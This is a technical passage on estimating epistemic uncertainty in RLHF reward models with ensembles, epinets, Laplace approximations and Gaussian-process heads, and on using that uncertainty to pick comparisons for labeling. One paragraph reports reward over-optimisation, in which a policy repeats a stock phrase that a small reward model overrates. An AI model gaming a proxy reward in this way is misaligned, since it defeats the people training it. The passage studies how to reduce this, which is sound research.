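An ensemble has collapsed when its members are so similar that their disagreement carries almost no information. The clearest sign is that their predicted preference probabilities have near-zero variance on nearly every held-out comparison, including those the ensemble gets wrong. Another sign is that the averaged prediction is no more accurate than a typical member's.

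It also helps to count how often all the members are wrong on the same comparison. If five members are each right 70% of the time and make independent errors, all five will be wrong on about 0.2% of comparisons. If they make identical errors, the figure is 30%. Real ensembles fall in between, and noisy labels raise the figure, because even a perfect reward model will disagree with a rater who made an unusual choice. If the members agree much more with one another than with a reward model of similar accuracy from a different family, they probably share errors that their variance does not reflect.

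Large disagreement does not prove that an ensemble works well either. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, report wide variation among ten reward models based on Gemma-2B. They found that the variation persists in reward differences, so arbitrary constant offsets do not explain it. The paper calls the models independently trained, but its appendix shows that they are ten linear heads on one frozen backbone. The heads trained for 2,060 steps with a peak learning rate of 0.00001, which lets each weight move by roughly 0.01. Random starting weights for a layer of this width are typically about that size, so much of the disagreement may come from initialization.

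A developer can test whether an ensemble's variance reflects epistemic uncertainty by training the ensemble on half the labeled comparisons and again on all of them, then checking where the variance fell. Epistemic uncertainty should fall on comparisons that resemble the added ones and stay higher elsewhere. If the variance barely changes, or falls by the same proportion everywhere, it is a poor guide to which comparisons people should label next.

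## Epinets and other small uncertainty heads

Unlike LoRA adapters, small heads with different random weights disagree from the start. The backbone also processes each answer only once, however many heads there are. However, the heads' disagreement is difficult to preserve where labels are missing. The usual solution is to add a different random function to each head and keep that function fixed during training.

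### Epistemic neural networks

In *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021), Osband, Wen and colleagues proposed a general form that covers ensembles and several other methods. An epistemic neural network takes an extra input z, the epistemic index, sampled at random from a fixed distribution. For a reward model, the output becomes r(x, y, z). If the preference probability for a comparison varies with z, the model has epistemic uncertainty about that comparison. An ensemble of ten reward models is a simple case, in which z is a whole number from 1 to 10 that selects the model.

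The researchers evaluate these networks by their joint predictions, the probabilities they give to several labels at once. In the earlier example, four models either all gave a preference probability of 0.5 or split between 0.1 and 0.9. The two sets predict a single vote equally well, but the predicted chance that two raters agree is 0.5 for the first set and 0.82 for the second. Scoring joint predictions therefore tests epistemic uncertainty in a way that scoring single votes can't.

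To run this test on preference data, developers need separate votes from several raters, or a simulated rater with known probabilities. In their image experiments, Osband and colleagues repeated the same image and label several times within a group, which is reasonable when nearly everyone would give that label. Repeating one human vote in the same way would favour a reward model that treats all disagreement among raters as epistemic.

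### How an epinet computes a reward

The epinet is a small network that turns an ordinary model into an epistemic neural network. Applied to a reward model, it works like this:

1. The backbone turns the prompt and answer into an embedding φ, and the ordinary head computes a base reward μ(x, y).
2. The epinet receives φ, but the software blocks gradients from flowing back, so training the epinet doesn't change the backbone.
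3. The software draws an index z, a vector of D independent standard normal numbers.
4. A trainable network g takes φ and z and outputs D numbers. Their dot product with z is the learned correction.
5. A prior network p, with random weights that never change, produces a second correction in the same way.
6. The reward is the sum of the base reward and both corrections.

As a formula,

r(x, y, z) = μ(x, y) + g(φ, z)ᵀz + α p(φ, z)ᵀz,

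where α is the prior scale. Another draw of z requires repeating only steps 3 to 6. Osband and colleagues found that blocking the gradients in step 2 made the model perform more reliably on new data.

They trained their classifiers with the usual log loss and a penalty on large weights. The equivalent for comparisons is the average, over comparisons and draws of z, of

−log σ(r(x, y⁺, z) − r(x, y⁻, z)),

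plus λ‖θ‖², where θ contains all the trainable weights. Each training step needs only a few draws, such as five or ten. The two answers in a comparison must share the same z, both in training and when measuring uncertainty. Otherwise, anything the epinet adds to every answer to a prompt fails to cancel, which brings back the problem of arbitrary constants.

### What the fixed prior does

This loss does not encourage disagreement. The model is trained to fit the same votes for every z, and the variation that remains away from the data comes mainly from the prior network.

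For example, suppose the embedding has two features, and the training comparisons differ only in the first. When one answer has one more unit of that feature than the other, raters choose it 95% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of about 3. Two heads each have a linear prior and a linear trainable part that starts at zero. Head A's prior adds 1 per unit of the first feature and 2 per unit of the second, while Head B's prior subtracts 1 per unit of either.

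| Difference between the answers | Head | Prior | Trained part | Sum | Preference probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit of the first feature | A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.95 |
| One unit of the first feature | B | −1 | 4 | 3 | 0.95 |
| One unit of the second feature | A | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.88 |
| One unit of the second feature | B | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0.27 |

On familiar comparisons, the trained parts offset the priors, so the heads give the same output. The second feature never varies in training, so the trained parts stay at zero for that feature and the result depends only on the priors. The variance of the preference probability is 0 for the familiar comparison and 0.09 for the unfamiliar one. Without priors, both heads would give 0.5 for the unfamiliar comparison, which would look like agreement that raters are split.

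Ordinary ensembles can fail in a similar way. In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) fitted small networks to eleven points on a line, with a target of zero everywhere except at the right-hand end. An ensemble of networks that differed only in their random initialization showed almost no uncertainty anywhere. Bootstrap resampling produced uncertainty beyond the right-hand end, because some resampled datasets omitted the nonzero point. It produced almost none beyond the left-hand end, because every resampled dataset contained only zeros there. By the same logic, if every training comparison favours the longer answer, resampling will never produce a head that learned otherwise.

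Even when the training data cover every feature, the reward stays uncertain if the votes are few and noisy. The prior network misses some of this uncertainty when all the heads fit the same votes. In its main theorem, the epinet paper therefore adds a small random error, which depends on z, to each label. For linear regression with normally distributed noise, the epinet's predictions then approach the exact Bayesian posterior as the index grows. For classification with noisy labels, the paper suggests leaving out a random subset of the data for each z, which in principle suits preference votes too.

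### Ensembles of small heads

A simpler design replaces the continuous index with K separate heads:

r_k(x, y) = h_k(φ) + α p_k(φ).

Here h_k is a small trainable network and p_k is its fixed prior network. Each head has its own Bradley-Terry loss. These heads are easier to build and debug than an epinet because each is an ordinary network that a developer can inspect on its own.

Some versions omit the prior networks and use only the penalty for moving away from the random starting weights. In the example above, this penalty would keep each head's weight on the second feature at its random starting value, while ordinary weight decay would pull both weights to zero. In linear regression, the penalty and the prior network are equivalent, and Osband and colleagues proved that either one produces draws from the exact posterior if suitable noise is added to the labels.

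Fixed priors and the penalty are not equivalent in deeper networks. The 2018 paper compared them in reinforcement learning problems where an agent had to find a rare reward. In one, the agent crossed a grid where only one sequence of moves led to the reward. Ensembles of 20 networks with fixed priors solved much larger grids than ensembles with the penalty, which hardly helped. In another task, only the ensemble with fixed priors learned to swing up a pole and balance it. The researchers suggest that a penalty on a huge number of weights controls the network's output only loosely.

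Those agents trained whole networks from scratch, so the gap may be smaller for a head with one or two hidden layers. *RewardUQ* and the Gemini Nano experiment described below use only the penalty, so neither shows which method is better for reward models. A fixed prior is probably the safer choice, since it takes little extra computation and lets you choose starting weights that train well.

### Choosing training labels for BERT

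After Gleave and Irving's negative result with full ensembles, Irving and several other DeepMind researchers tried epinets on easier tasks (Osband, Asghari et al., 2023, *Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks*). They added an epinet to BERT, a language model with about 100 million parameters, and fine-tuned it on eight classification tasks from the GLUE benchmark, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. At each training step, they drew 40 random examples and trained on the four whose predicted class probabilities varied most with the epinet's index.

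On average, the epinet needed about half the labels to match an ordinary BERT model trained on all of them. The researchers tuned the ordinary model separately for each number of labels, which made it a demanding baseline. Choosing which examples to label by the variance of the probabilities worked as well as choosing them by mutual information. An epinet trained on randomly chosen examples did much worse, so the choice of examples, rather than the extra network, reduced the number of labels needed.

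The results support uncertainty-guided labeling more strongly than they support epinets. Ensembles and dropout sampling also saved many labels, although the epinet did best on MNLI, the largest task, and needed less computation. Choosing examples by entropy or by the margin between the top two classes beat the full-data baseline on MNLI when the model had an epinet, but never matched it with an ordinary BERT model. Osband and colleagues explain that MNLI has few noisy labels, so an example with a probability near 0.5 is usually one the model hasn't learned yet. Human preferences are much noisier, so these experiments don't show that preference data would allow a similar saving.

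### Choosing answer pairs with Gemini Nano

In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) applied the approach to reward models. They put ten heads on the frozen backbone of Gemini Nano, a small Google language model. Each head had two hidden layers of 128 units, and training penalized its weights for moving away from their starting values.

The researchers simulated human raters with a reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro and trained on Anthropic's public comparisons. This model agreed with about 75% of held-out human choices. They sampled each simulated choice from the model's Bradley-Terry probability, so two samples for the same pair of responses matched only 62% of the time on average.

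For each prompt, Gemini Nano wrote 100 answers, and one of four selection rules chose two for the simulated rater to compare:

- Passive exploration took two answers at random.
- Boltzmann exploration used a single reward model and favoured answers with high scores.
- Infomax took the pair with the largest variance in preference probability across heads.
- Double Thompson sampling drew a head at random and took its favourite answer, then drew further heads until one had a different favourite.

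The researchers tested each resulting reward model by having it pick the best of 100 answers to each new prompt. The simulated rater then compared each pick with a single ordinary answer from Gemini Nano. Double Thompson sampling did best, matching the result of 30,000 passive comparisons with about a tenth as many labels. Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind, perhaps because it kept collecting labels for answers that were already clearly bad.

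Double Thompson sampling has an advantage in this test because it collects votes on answers that might be the best, and the test depends only on which answer ranks first. But Boltzmann exploration also favours high-scoring answers and did much worse, so the heads' disagreement seems to have been useful for more than directing labels to good answers.

The tenfold figure is less certain. Every method trained on only its latest 3,200 labels, so by the end of a 30,000-label run the passive method was no longer training on most of its labels, which may have exaggerated the saving. The simulated rater also came from the same model family as the reward model, so Gemini Nano's embeddings may have captured the rater's preferences unusually well. And the policy never changed, so the experiment didn't test the heads on the unfamiliar answers that reinforcement learning produces.

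*RewardUQ* lists two other 2024 papers that used ensembles of small multilayer heads. In 2026, Asghari and colleagues extended the approach to 100 heads with fixed prior networks and a policy that changes during labeling.

### What the heads cannot see

Like LoRA adapters, heads can disagree only about differences that the backbone represents, and the embedding must also preserve those differences. If two answers have the same embedding, every head gives a preference probability of 0.5, and the comparison looks like one on which raters are evenly split. A stronger prior doesn't help, because the prior network takes the same embedding as input. The problem is worse when a flawed answer has nearly the same embedding as many good ones, because every head will confidently give it a high reward.

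An uncertainty head can't recover information that an earlier layer computed and the last layer dropped, but LoRA adapters can at least pass it on. Dwaracherla and colleagues name the head-only design as a limitation of their work and suggest tuning the backbone as well.

In their image experiments, Osband and colleagues partly bypassed the embedding by adding prior networks that take the image itself as input. These networks can create disagreement about features the embedding leaves out. The trainable part doesn't receive those features, so it can't learn to cancel the disagreement, which may remain however many labels people provide. The BERT version used only a prior network that takes the embedding as input.

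Improving the embedding is a more promising remedy. *RewardUQ* found that heads on a fixed backbone did much better when the backbone had already been trained as a reward model. Asghari and colleagues keep training the backbone through a separate main head as labels arrive, but keep the uncertainty heads' gradients from reaching it. The backbone may still discard features that rarely affected earlier votes, and they list modeling uncertainty deeper in the network as future work. Updating the backbone also changes the inputs to the prior networks, so the uncertainty heads need regular retraining.

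A developer can check for a particular blind spot. For example, they could collect pairs of programs that are identical except for a bug in one of them, and train a new classifier to identify the buggy program from the embeddings. If the classifier does no better than chance on held-out pairs, disagreement between heads is very unlikely to reveal such bugs.

### Choosing the index, the heads and the prior

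The published settings are fairly modest. *LoRA-Ensemble*, which compares uncertainty methods on images, includes a later independent implementation of the epinet.

| | Backbone | Index size or number of heads | Trainable part | Source of diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Epistemic Neural Networks*, on ImageNet | Frozen image model | Index of 30 | One hidden layer of 50 units | Fixed priors on the embedding and the image |
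| *Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks* | BERT, fine-tuned | Index of 10 | Two hidden layers of 50 units | Fixed prior on the embedding |
| *LoRA-Ensemble* | Vision transformer, fine-tuned | Index of 10, with 16 epinets | Two hidden layers of 256 units | Fixed prior networks |
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | Gemini Nano, frozen | 10 heads | Two hidden layers of 128 units | Penalty for leaving the starting weights |

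A larger index improved joint predictions in the epinet paper's tests. The size of the index z, D, is different from the number of draws of z. Many prior networks multiply D fixed random functions by the D entries of z and add the results, so even a thousand draws are mixtures of the same D functions. If those functions have roughly normal outputs, the relative error of the untrained variance at any one answer is √(2/D), which is 45% when D is 10 and 26% when D is 30. Ten separate heads have a similar error of 47%. Extra draws measure the epinet's own variance more precisely but don't remove this error.

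Dwaracherla and colleagues found little improvement beyond about ten heads, but they measured the quality of the chosen answers under double Thompson sampling, which uses only a few heads at a time. Extra heads are more useful for a rule that ranks comparisons by variance. Such a rule should also use every head once. The infomax rule in their experiment instead drew 30 indices at random from only ten heads, which adds unnecessary noise.

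The prior scale matters more than the exact size of the network. In the epinet paper's tests on artificial data, joint predictions became worse when the scale was either too small or too large. The BERT experiments were less sensitive and used a scale of 1. The number itself means little without knowing how large the prior network's outputs are, so it is better to measure the spread of reward differences before training:

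- With a standard deviation of 0.1, nearly every head starts with a preference probability between 0.45 and 0.55.
- With a standard deviation of 1, about two thirds of the heads start between 0.27 and 0.73.
- With a standard deviation of 10, more than three quarters of the heads start at least 95% sure of a winner.

A standard deviation of 1 to 3 seems a sensible starting point, because it lets the heads disagree substantially without making most of their predictions overconfident before they are trained on any votes.

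To test the prior's strength, a developer can leave one topic out of the training data and compare the heads' variance on that topic with their variance on familiar ones. If the prior is too weak, the heads agree about equally well on both, and using variance to choose what to label is little better than choosing at random. In the pole-balancing task, agents with a weak prior soon settled on doing nothing. If the prior is too strong, the heads keep disagreeing on comparisons much like those in the training data, and individual heads are clearly less accurate than the main reward model. More labels eventually correct this, but a few thousand may not be enough.

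The penalty that pulls weights towards their starting values needs similar tuning, and it should weaken as labels accumulate. Dwaracherla and colleagues divided its strength by the number of labels collected so far, following the Bayesian principle that a prior should have less influence as evidence grows. If the variance on some unfamiliar answers stays near zero even after a large increase in the prior scale, the problem is probably the embedding rather than the prior.

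## Laplace approximations and Gaussian-process heads

An ensemble estimates uncertainty by training several heads. When the head is a single linear map, a developer can instead train it once and use the last-layer Laplace approximation to estimate how much the weights could vary while still fitting the training data well. The approximation puts a Gaussian distribution over the head's weights. The distribution is narrow in directions where a small change to the weights raises the training loss a lot, and wide in directions where the loss hardly changes.

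### Deriving the variance of a comparison

Let θ be the head's weights, so that the reward is θᵀφ(x, y), where φ(x, y) is the embedding. For two answers to the same prompt, let d be the difference between their embeddings, which makes the predicted reward difference θᵀd. The derivation has five steps:

1. Fit the head by minimising Σ −log σ(θᵀdᵢ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖², where dᵢ is the chosen answer's embedding minus the rejected one's. The penalty corresponds to a Gaussian prior with variance 1/λ for each weight. Call the solution θ̂.
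2. Differentiate this loss twice. The second derivative of −log σ(t) is σ′(t) = σ(t)(1 − σ(t)), which gives the matrix H = λI + Σ wᵢdᵢdᵢᵀ, with wᵢ = σ′(θ̂ᵀdᵢ).
3. Approximate the loss near θ̂ by its minimum value plus ½(θ − θ̂)ᵀH(θ − θ̂). There is no linear term because the slope at the minimum is zero.
4. The posterior probability of θ is proportional to e raised to minus the loss, so it is roughly Gaussian with mean θ̂ and covariance H⁻¹.
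5. The reward difference for a new pair then has mean θ̂ᵀd and variance dᵀH⁻¹d.

The weight w is 0.25 when the model predicts equal rewards, 0.20 for a gap of 1 and 0.045 for a gap of 3. Votes on pairs with a large gap get less weight because raters would nearly always pick the same answer whether the gap was 3 or 4. The rater's choice affects H only through θ̂, so a developer can estimate how much a label would reduce the variance before paying for it.

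The scale of λ is easy to get wrong because H uses the sum of the losses, while training code usually minimises their average. With an averaged loss, the training penalty has to use λ divided by the number of comparisons. The formulas in *RewardUQ* use the same λ with an averaged loss and a summed H. Taken literally, they would make the training penalty 62,000 times stronger than the one in H on a dataset of 62,000 comparisons.

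### A worked example

Suppose the embedding has two features, and the answers in each of the 100 training pairs differ by d = (1, 0). Raters split evenly, so w = 0.25, and the prior has λ = 1. Then H is a diagonal matrix with diagonal entries 1 + 100 × 0.25 = 26 and 1.

| New pair | Variance | Standard deviation | Standard deviation after four more labels on such pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = (1, 0) | 1/26 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
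| d = (0, 1) | 1 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

If the predicted reward difference is zero for both pairs, the preference probability very likely lies between 0.40 and 0.60 for the familiar pair and between 0.12 and 0.88 for the unfamiliar one. Four labels would narrow the range considerably for the unfamiliar pair but barely change it for the familiar one.

Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, use a similar case to show how random labeling can fail. The answers differ by (1, 0) in all but one of their prompts, and by (−0.5, 0.87) in the exceptional one. When there are far more prompts than labels, random selection usually misses the exceptional prompt, and the fitted head scores the wrong answer higher there. With the H above, that pair has a standard deviation of 0.87, so a rule that picks the largest variance would send it to a rater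 early. However, the theorem concerns a model's performance on its worst prompt. The model trained on randomly selected prompts still does very well on average, since it ranks the answers to every other prompt correctly.

Computing the variance from each answer's own embedding instead of d brings back the problem of arbitrary constants. Suppose both embeddings contain a third feature that describes the prompt and equals 3. It cancels in every comparison, so its entry in H stays at 1 no matter how many labels people provide. The variance of each reward, φᵀH⁻¹φ, is then at least 9, even for a familiar pair whose reward difference has a standard deviation of 0.20. *RewardUQ* computes its intervals from single embeddings, so they can include this extra uncertainty, although its Bayesian linear head still ranked highest in most settings.

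### Answers with nearly equal embeddings

Like other small heads, a linear head can't separate answers that have the same embedding, and it has nearly the same problem when the embeddings are close. If d is the difference between two embeddings, the variance dᵀH⁻¹d is at most ‖d‖²/λ. So if a working program and a subtly broken one have embeddings only 0.01 apart, the standard deviation with λ = 1 is at most 0.01.

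Ranking pairs by variance makes this worse, because the variance grows with the square of the distance between the embeddings. The highest-ranked pairs will tend to be ones like a fluent answer and a garbled one, and raters may never see a pair that differs in one decisive detail. It would be sensible to reserve some labels for pairs that have close embeddings but differ by another signal, such as a unit test that only one program passes.

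The linear head also can't account for where a pair lies in the embedding space, because d doesn't contain that information. Suppose one feature tracks length, and the training pairs compare 100-word answers with 200-word answers. A pair of answers with 1,000 and 1,100 words can have the same d, and so the same low variance, but raters who prefer 200 words to 100 may not prefer 1,100 to 1,000.

### Leaving out the weights

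Each w depends on θ̂, so refitting the head changes every term in H. Das and colleagues include the weights in the theoretical version of their algorithm, but *RewardUQ* reports that they leave them out in practice, and does the same. A new comparison then simply adds ddᵀ to H, and the inverse changes by

−(H⁻¹d)(H⁻¹d)ᵀ / (1 + dᵀH⁻¹d),

so the software never has to go back to old comparisons.

In the worked example, leaving out w changes the entries of H to 101 and 1 and lowers the standard deviation for the familiar pair from 0.20 to 0.10. Since w is never more than 0.25, this overstates the information in each vote by a factor of at least four. If every w were 0.25, multiplying λ by four would restore the original ranking of pairs, but no choice of λ corrects for differences between the weights. For example, 100 votes on pairs with a predicted gap of 3 provide about as much information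 as 18 votes on evenly matched pairs, but they count as 100 in the simplified H.

Dropping the weights does limited harm if the goal is to predict which answer raters prefer. In directions with lopsided pairs, it may be uncertain whether the reward gap is 2.5 or 3.5, but the preference probability is above 0.9 either way. Still, there is little reason to drop the weights when labels arrive in batches. For 100,000 stored comparisons and embeddings of 4,096 numbers, recomputing H takes about 1.7 trillion multiplications, which a modern GPU can do in seconds.

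When labels arrive one at a time, another option is a Kalman filter, which updates a Gaussian estimate after each observation. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) applies an extended Kalman filter to a low-dimensional subspace of the reward model's parameters, so it doesn't need a covariance matrix for the whole network.

### Choosing answer pairs with a last-layer approximation

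Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, built a complete labeling loop around this approximation. They compute the exact H for the reward model's final layer, which has about 512 parameters. For each prompt, the policy writes several candidate answers, and the selection rule picks two:

1. Draw one set of rewards from the Gaussian and take the answer with the highest draw.
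2. Give every other answer a "sparring" score, which is high for answers likely to win, and a variance score, which is the variance of the probability that the first answer beats it.
3. Standardize both scores across the candidates and add them, with weight α on sparring and 1 − α on variance.
4. Take the answer with the highest total as the rival.

The first experiments tested whether the Laplace method could find the minimum of the Rosenbrock function, a curved valley often used to test optimizers, using only comparisons between points. The alternative was preferential Bayesian optimization, which fits a Gaussian process directly to the comparisons. With two variables, the Laplace method ended with 44% less error on average over five runs. With ten variables, the Gaussian process ran out of memory after 650 comparisons, while the Laplace method completed all 4,000. In 38 runs on the two-variable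 problem, α = 0.5 needed the fewest comparisons. These results show that a small Bayesian layer on a neural network scales better than a full Gaussian process, but they provide little evidence about judging text because the task didn't involve language.

In the language experiment, both the policy and the reward model started from Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters. The prompts came from Anthropic's public dialogue data, and another reward model, PairRM, stood in for the human raters. Cercola and colleagues updated the reward model after every 200 comparisons and measured its accuracy on held-out comparisons:

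| Selection rule | 1,400 comparisons, average of three runs | 3,500 comparisons, one run |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 56.1% | 54.9% |
| α = 0 (variance only) | 59.6% | 58.7% |
| α = 0.2 | 58.5% | 58.9% |
| α = 0.5 | 59.7% | 61.6% |
| α = 0.8 | 57.7% | 61.5% |
| α = 1 (sparring only) | 59.3% | 63.5% |

Every setting beat random pairs, by up to 3.6 points in the smaller experiment and 8.6 in the larger one. But the larger experiment was run only once, and its random baseline did worse than the baseline with 1,400 comparisons, which suggests that differences of a point or two are noise.

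It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the uncertainty estimates. The best result in the larger experiment used α = 1, where the variance does not affect the choice of rival. Cercola and colleagues suggest that exploration becomes less useful once the reward model is accurate enough, but an accuracy of about 60% seems too low for that. A simpler explanation is that comparing two strong answers is more informative than comparing two random ones. The Gaussian still influences the first answer through the random draw, so a fair test would need a baseline that picks high-scoring answers without any uncertainty estimate. Cercola and colleagues did not include one. Dwaracherla and colleagues did in their Gemini Nano experiment, and it performed much worse than their best uncertainty-based rule.

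The Gaussian approximation also covers only the 512 or so parameters in the head, although training changed the last two layers, which have about 6 million. It leaves out uncertainty about the embedding and goes out of date whenever the embedding changes. Cercola and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only the reward model's accuracy, with a simulated rater, and did not test the resulting policy.

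### Extending the Gaussian to LoRA adapters

Laplace-LoRA, which Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, puts the Gaussian over the weights of a LoRA adapter instead of the head alone. Developers train the adapter as usual, then compute the curvature H. Near the trained weights, the reward is roughly linear in the adapter weights. Under this approximation, the variance of the difference between two answers' rewards is gᵀH⁻¹g, where g is the difference between the gradients of those rewards with respect to the adapter weights. The last-layer formula is a special case, because the gradient of a linear head's reward with respect to the head's weights is the embedding.

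This partly addresses the problem of equal embeddings. When two answers have the same final embedding but different activations in earlier layers, their gradients usually differ, so the variance is above zero.

The difficulty is H's size. A rank-8 adapter for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model has about 6 million weights, so H would have about 36 trillion entries. Yang and colleagues use a Kronecker-factored approximation (K-FAC), which treats each layer separately and replaces its block of H with the product of two smaller matrices. *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes these as the covariance of the layer's inputs and the covariance of its outputs, the second computed from gradients. For an A matrix with 8 rows and 4,096 columns, the full block would have about a billion entries, while the two factors have 16.8 million and 64. The larger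 factor is still as big as the original weight matrix, so Yang and colleagues store only a low-rank version of it.

These savings require ignoring any relationship between layers, or between a layer's inputs and its gradients. Predictions also take more computation than with the last-layer method, which needs only the embedding that the reward model computes anyway. Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* that each new answer needs its own gradient, so the software has to run backpropagation at test time.

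### Penalizing uncertain rewards

Most of the same team then applied Laplace-LoRA to reward models in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024). They trained a 70-million-parameter reward model on labels from a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, which they treated as the truth. A 1.4-billion-parameter policy wrote 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. The small reward model picked the best of n answers, for various values of n, and the gold model scored the picks.

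With an ordinary reward model, the gold score eventually fell as n grew, because a larger pool contains more bad answers that the small model overrates. In a separate example of over-optimisation, a policy kept repeating "ensure integrity and quality", and the small model scored the answer 7.1 while the gold model scored it −0.9. Subtracting a multiple of the Laplace variance or standard deviation from each reward reduced over-optimisation. An ensemble of reward models also did much better than a single one, and applying Laplace-LoRA to each member improved results further.

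The variance penalty did slightly better than the standard-deviation penalty, possibly because part of the uncertainty in each reward is shared by all answers to a prompt. If the shared part is independent of the rest, it adds the same amount to every answer's variance penalty and doesn't affect the ranking. Standard deviations don't add in this way, so a large shared part can remove most of the difference between the answers' penalties.

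The experiment is encouraging, but the shift was fairly mild. Picking the best of 12,500 answers corresponds to a KL divergence of at most 8.4, while the policies in Zhai and colleagues' experiments moved past 50. Yang and colleagues also report that in reinforcement learning, the method reached the highest gold reward without a KL penalty. They did not test whether the uncertainty helps choose comparisons for labeling.

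### Newer benchmarks of Laplace-LoRA

Results on newer language models are less favourable. Samplawski and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on six sets of questions. Laplace-LoRA had the lowest calibration error of all the methods on two of them, BoolQ (1.2%) and OpenBookQA (1.9%). But on ARC-Easy its error was 33.8%, compared with 4.2% for ordinary fine-tuning. It answered 95% of those questions correctly, so it must have been badly underconfident.

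The same paper also trained models on OpenBookQA, a set of school-level science questions, and tested them on harder chemistry and physics questions. Laplace-LoRA was the best-calibrated method, with calibration errors of 14% in chemistry and 12% in physics, compared with 23% in both for ordinary fine-tuning. Its accuracy was 4 points lower in chemistry and 2 points lower in physics, although each test had only about 100 questions.

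*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) reports similarly inconsistent results. On ARC-Easy, Laplace-LoRA reduced calibration error from 17% to 5% for a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, but raised it from 8% to 16% for the 1.7-billion-parameter version. Laplace-LoRA also needed far more memory than the other methods as the models grew.

Samplawski and colleagues' active-learning test is closer to the problem of choosing which examples to label. They started a vision-language model with 10 labeled examples and added 10 more in each round, choosing those with the highest mutual information between the label and the model's weights. All the Bayesian methods except Laplace-LoRA gave better probability estimates than ordinary fine-tuning. They suspect that so few examples give a poor estimate of the curvature. If so, Laplace-LoRA is least reliable at the start of data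 collection, when guidance would be most valuable.

Temperature scaling, which divides all the model's outputs by a single number fitted on held-out data, often calibrated models as well as the Bayesian methods did. In a reward model, though, it divides every reward difference by the same number. This can correct overconfidence, but it leaves the order of the differences unchanged, so it doesn't measure epistemic uncertainty.

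None of these benchmarks used preference data, and their questions have correct answers, so the results don't reflect disagreement between raters. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026), which learns a distribution over adapter weights during training, also leaves RLHF to future work. It found the largest calibration gains under distribution shift, though methods applied after training still worked well for small shifts. For choosing preference labels, the last-layer version seems the better one to try first, because it is simpler and allows an exact H.

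### Heads that measure distance from the training data

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which nearby inputs tend to have similar outputs. Its uncertainty is low near the training data and rises further away, so it can reflect where a pair lies in the embedding space. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) introduced a practical version for deep networks, the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP). Xu and colleagues use it in their pairwise reward model, where the backbone turns the prompt and both answers into one embedding h. It works as follows:

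1. During training, spectral normalization limits the largest factor by which certain layers can stretch their input. The aim is to keep the distances between embeddings roughly in line with the distances between inputs.
2. A fixed random layer turns h into M features, ψ(h) = √(2s²/M) cos(Wh + b), where the software draws W and b once and s sets the overall scale.
3. A trainable linear map turns ψ(h) into a reward difference.
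4. After training, one more pass over the data computes the matrix τI + Σ p(1 − p)ψψᵀ, where p is each pair's predicted preference probability. Its inverse is Σ*.
5. For a new pair, the variance is ψᵀΣ*ψ.

Steps 4 and 5 are the last-layer Laplace approximation again, with ψ in place of d and τ in place of λ. The random features make the dot product of two feature vectors close to s² exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2), which is s² for identical embeddings and almost zero for distant ones. Suppose 100 evenly split comparisons all have the same embedding, with s = τ = 1. The standard deviation is then 0.20 at that embedding, 0.50 at a distance of 0.5, 0.80 at a distance of 1 and 0.99 at a distance of 2. It levels off at 1, so this head can distinguish familiar pairs from unfamiliar ones but can't rank pairs that are all far from the data.

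In the 2020 paper's tests on images and conversational requests, SNGP came close to a deep ensemble in calibration and in detecting unfamiliar inputs, and ran about as fast as a single ordinary network. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) counts it among the strongest single-model methods, but notes that it misses the uncertainty that arises when quite different solutions fit the data equally well. Xu and colleagues used SNGP's variance to decide which pairs to send to a stronger judge, which worked better than sending the same number at random.

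Spectral normalization is a limited safeguard against distorted distances. *Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness* (2021) explains that the network can still change distances between inputs, which can be useful because raw distances are not always meaningful. Xu and colleagues normalize only one linear layer in each transformer block, so the rest of the block can still distort distances. Even perfect preservation wouldn't help with subtle errors, because a proof with one digit changed would stay close to the original. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) tests Gaussian-process heads with and without spectral normalization, a comparison that would also make sense for reward models.

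The distances between embeddings must also be on a suitable scale for the head. If embeddings are typically 50 units apart, every input looks unfamiliar, and if they are 0.01 apart, every input looks familiar. The standard deviation of the entries in W determines which distances count as large. *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty estimation, sets it to 1.0 for one image dataset and 0.05 for another. A reasonable starting point is to rescale the embeddings so that the median distance between training pairs is 1 or 2.

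Using too few random features can make uncertainty estimates too low. *probly* uses 1,024 features. If 62,000 evenly matched comparisons spread over all 1,024 feature directions, they add about 15 to the precision in each direction, and the standard deviation for a completely unfamiliar pair falls from 1 to 0.25. Datasets of that size probably need several thousand features.

A developer could also use these features with an ordinary reward model by computing ψ for each answer separately and using the difference between the two vectors as d. The variance would then depend on where the pair lies, and each answer would need only one backbone run. A pair of answers with equal embeddings would still have a variance of zero.

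### Choosing λ

The prior precision λ determines how much more uncertain unfamiliar pairs are than familiar ones. In the worked example, λ = 100 gives nearly equal standard deviations, 0.09 for the familiar pair and 0.10 for the unfamiliar one, while λ = 0.01 gives 0.20 and 10. An unfamiliar pair has a standard deviation of ‖d‖/√λ, so the sensible range for λ depends on the size of the embeddings. If the typical length of d is 20, a λ between 44 and 400 keeps this standard deviation between 1 and 3, the same target as for small heads.

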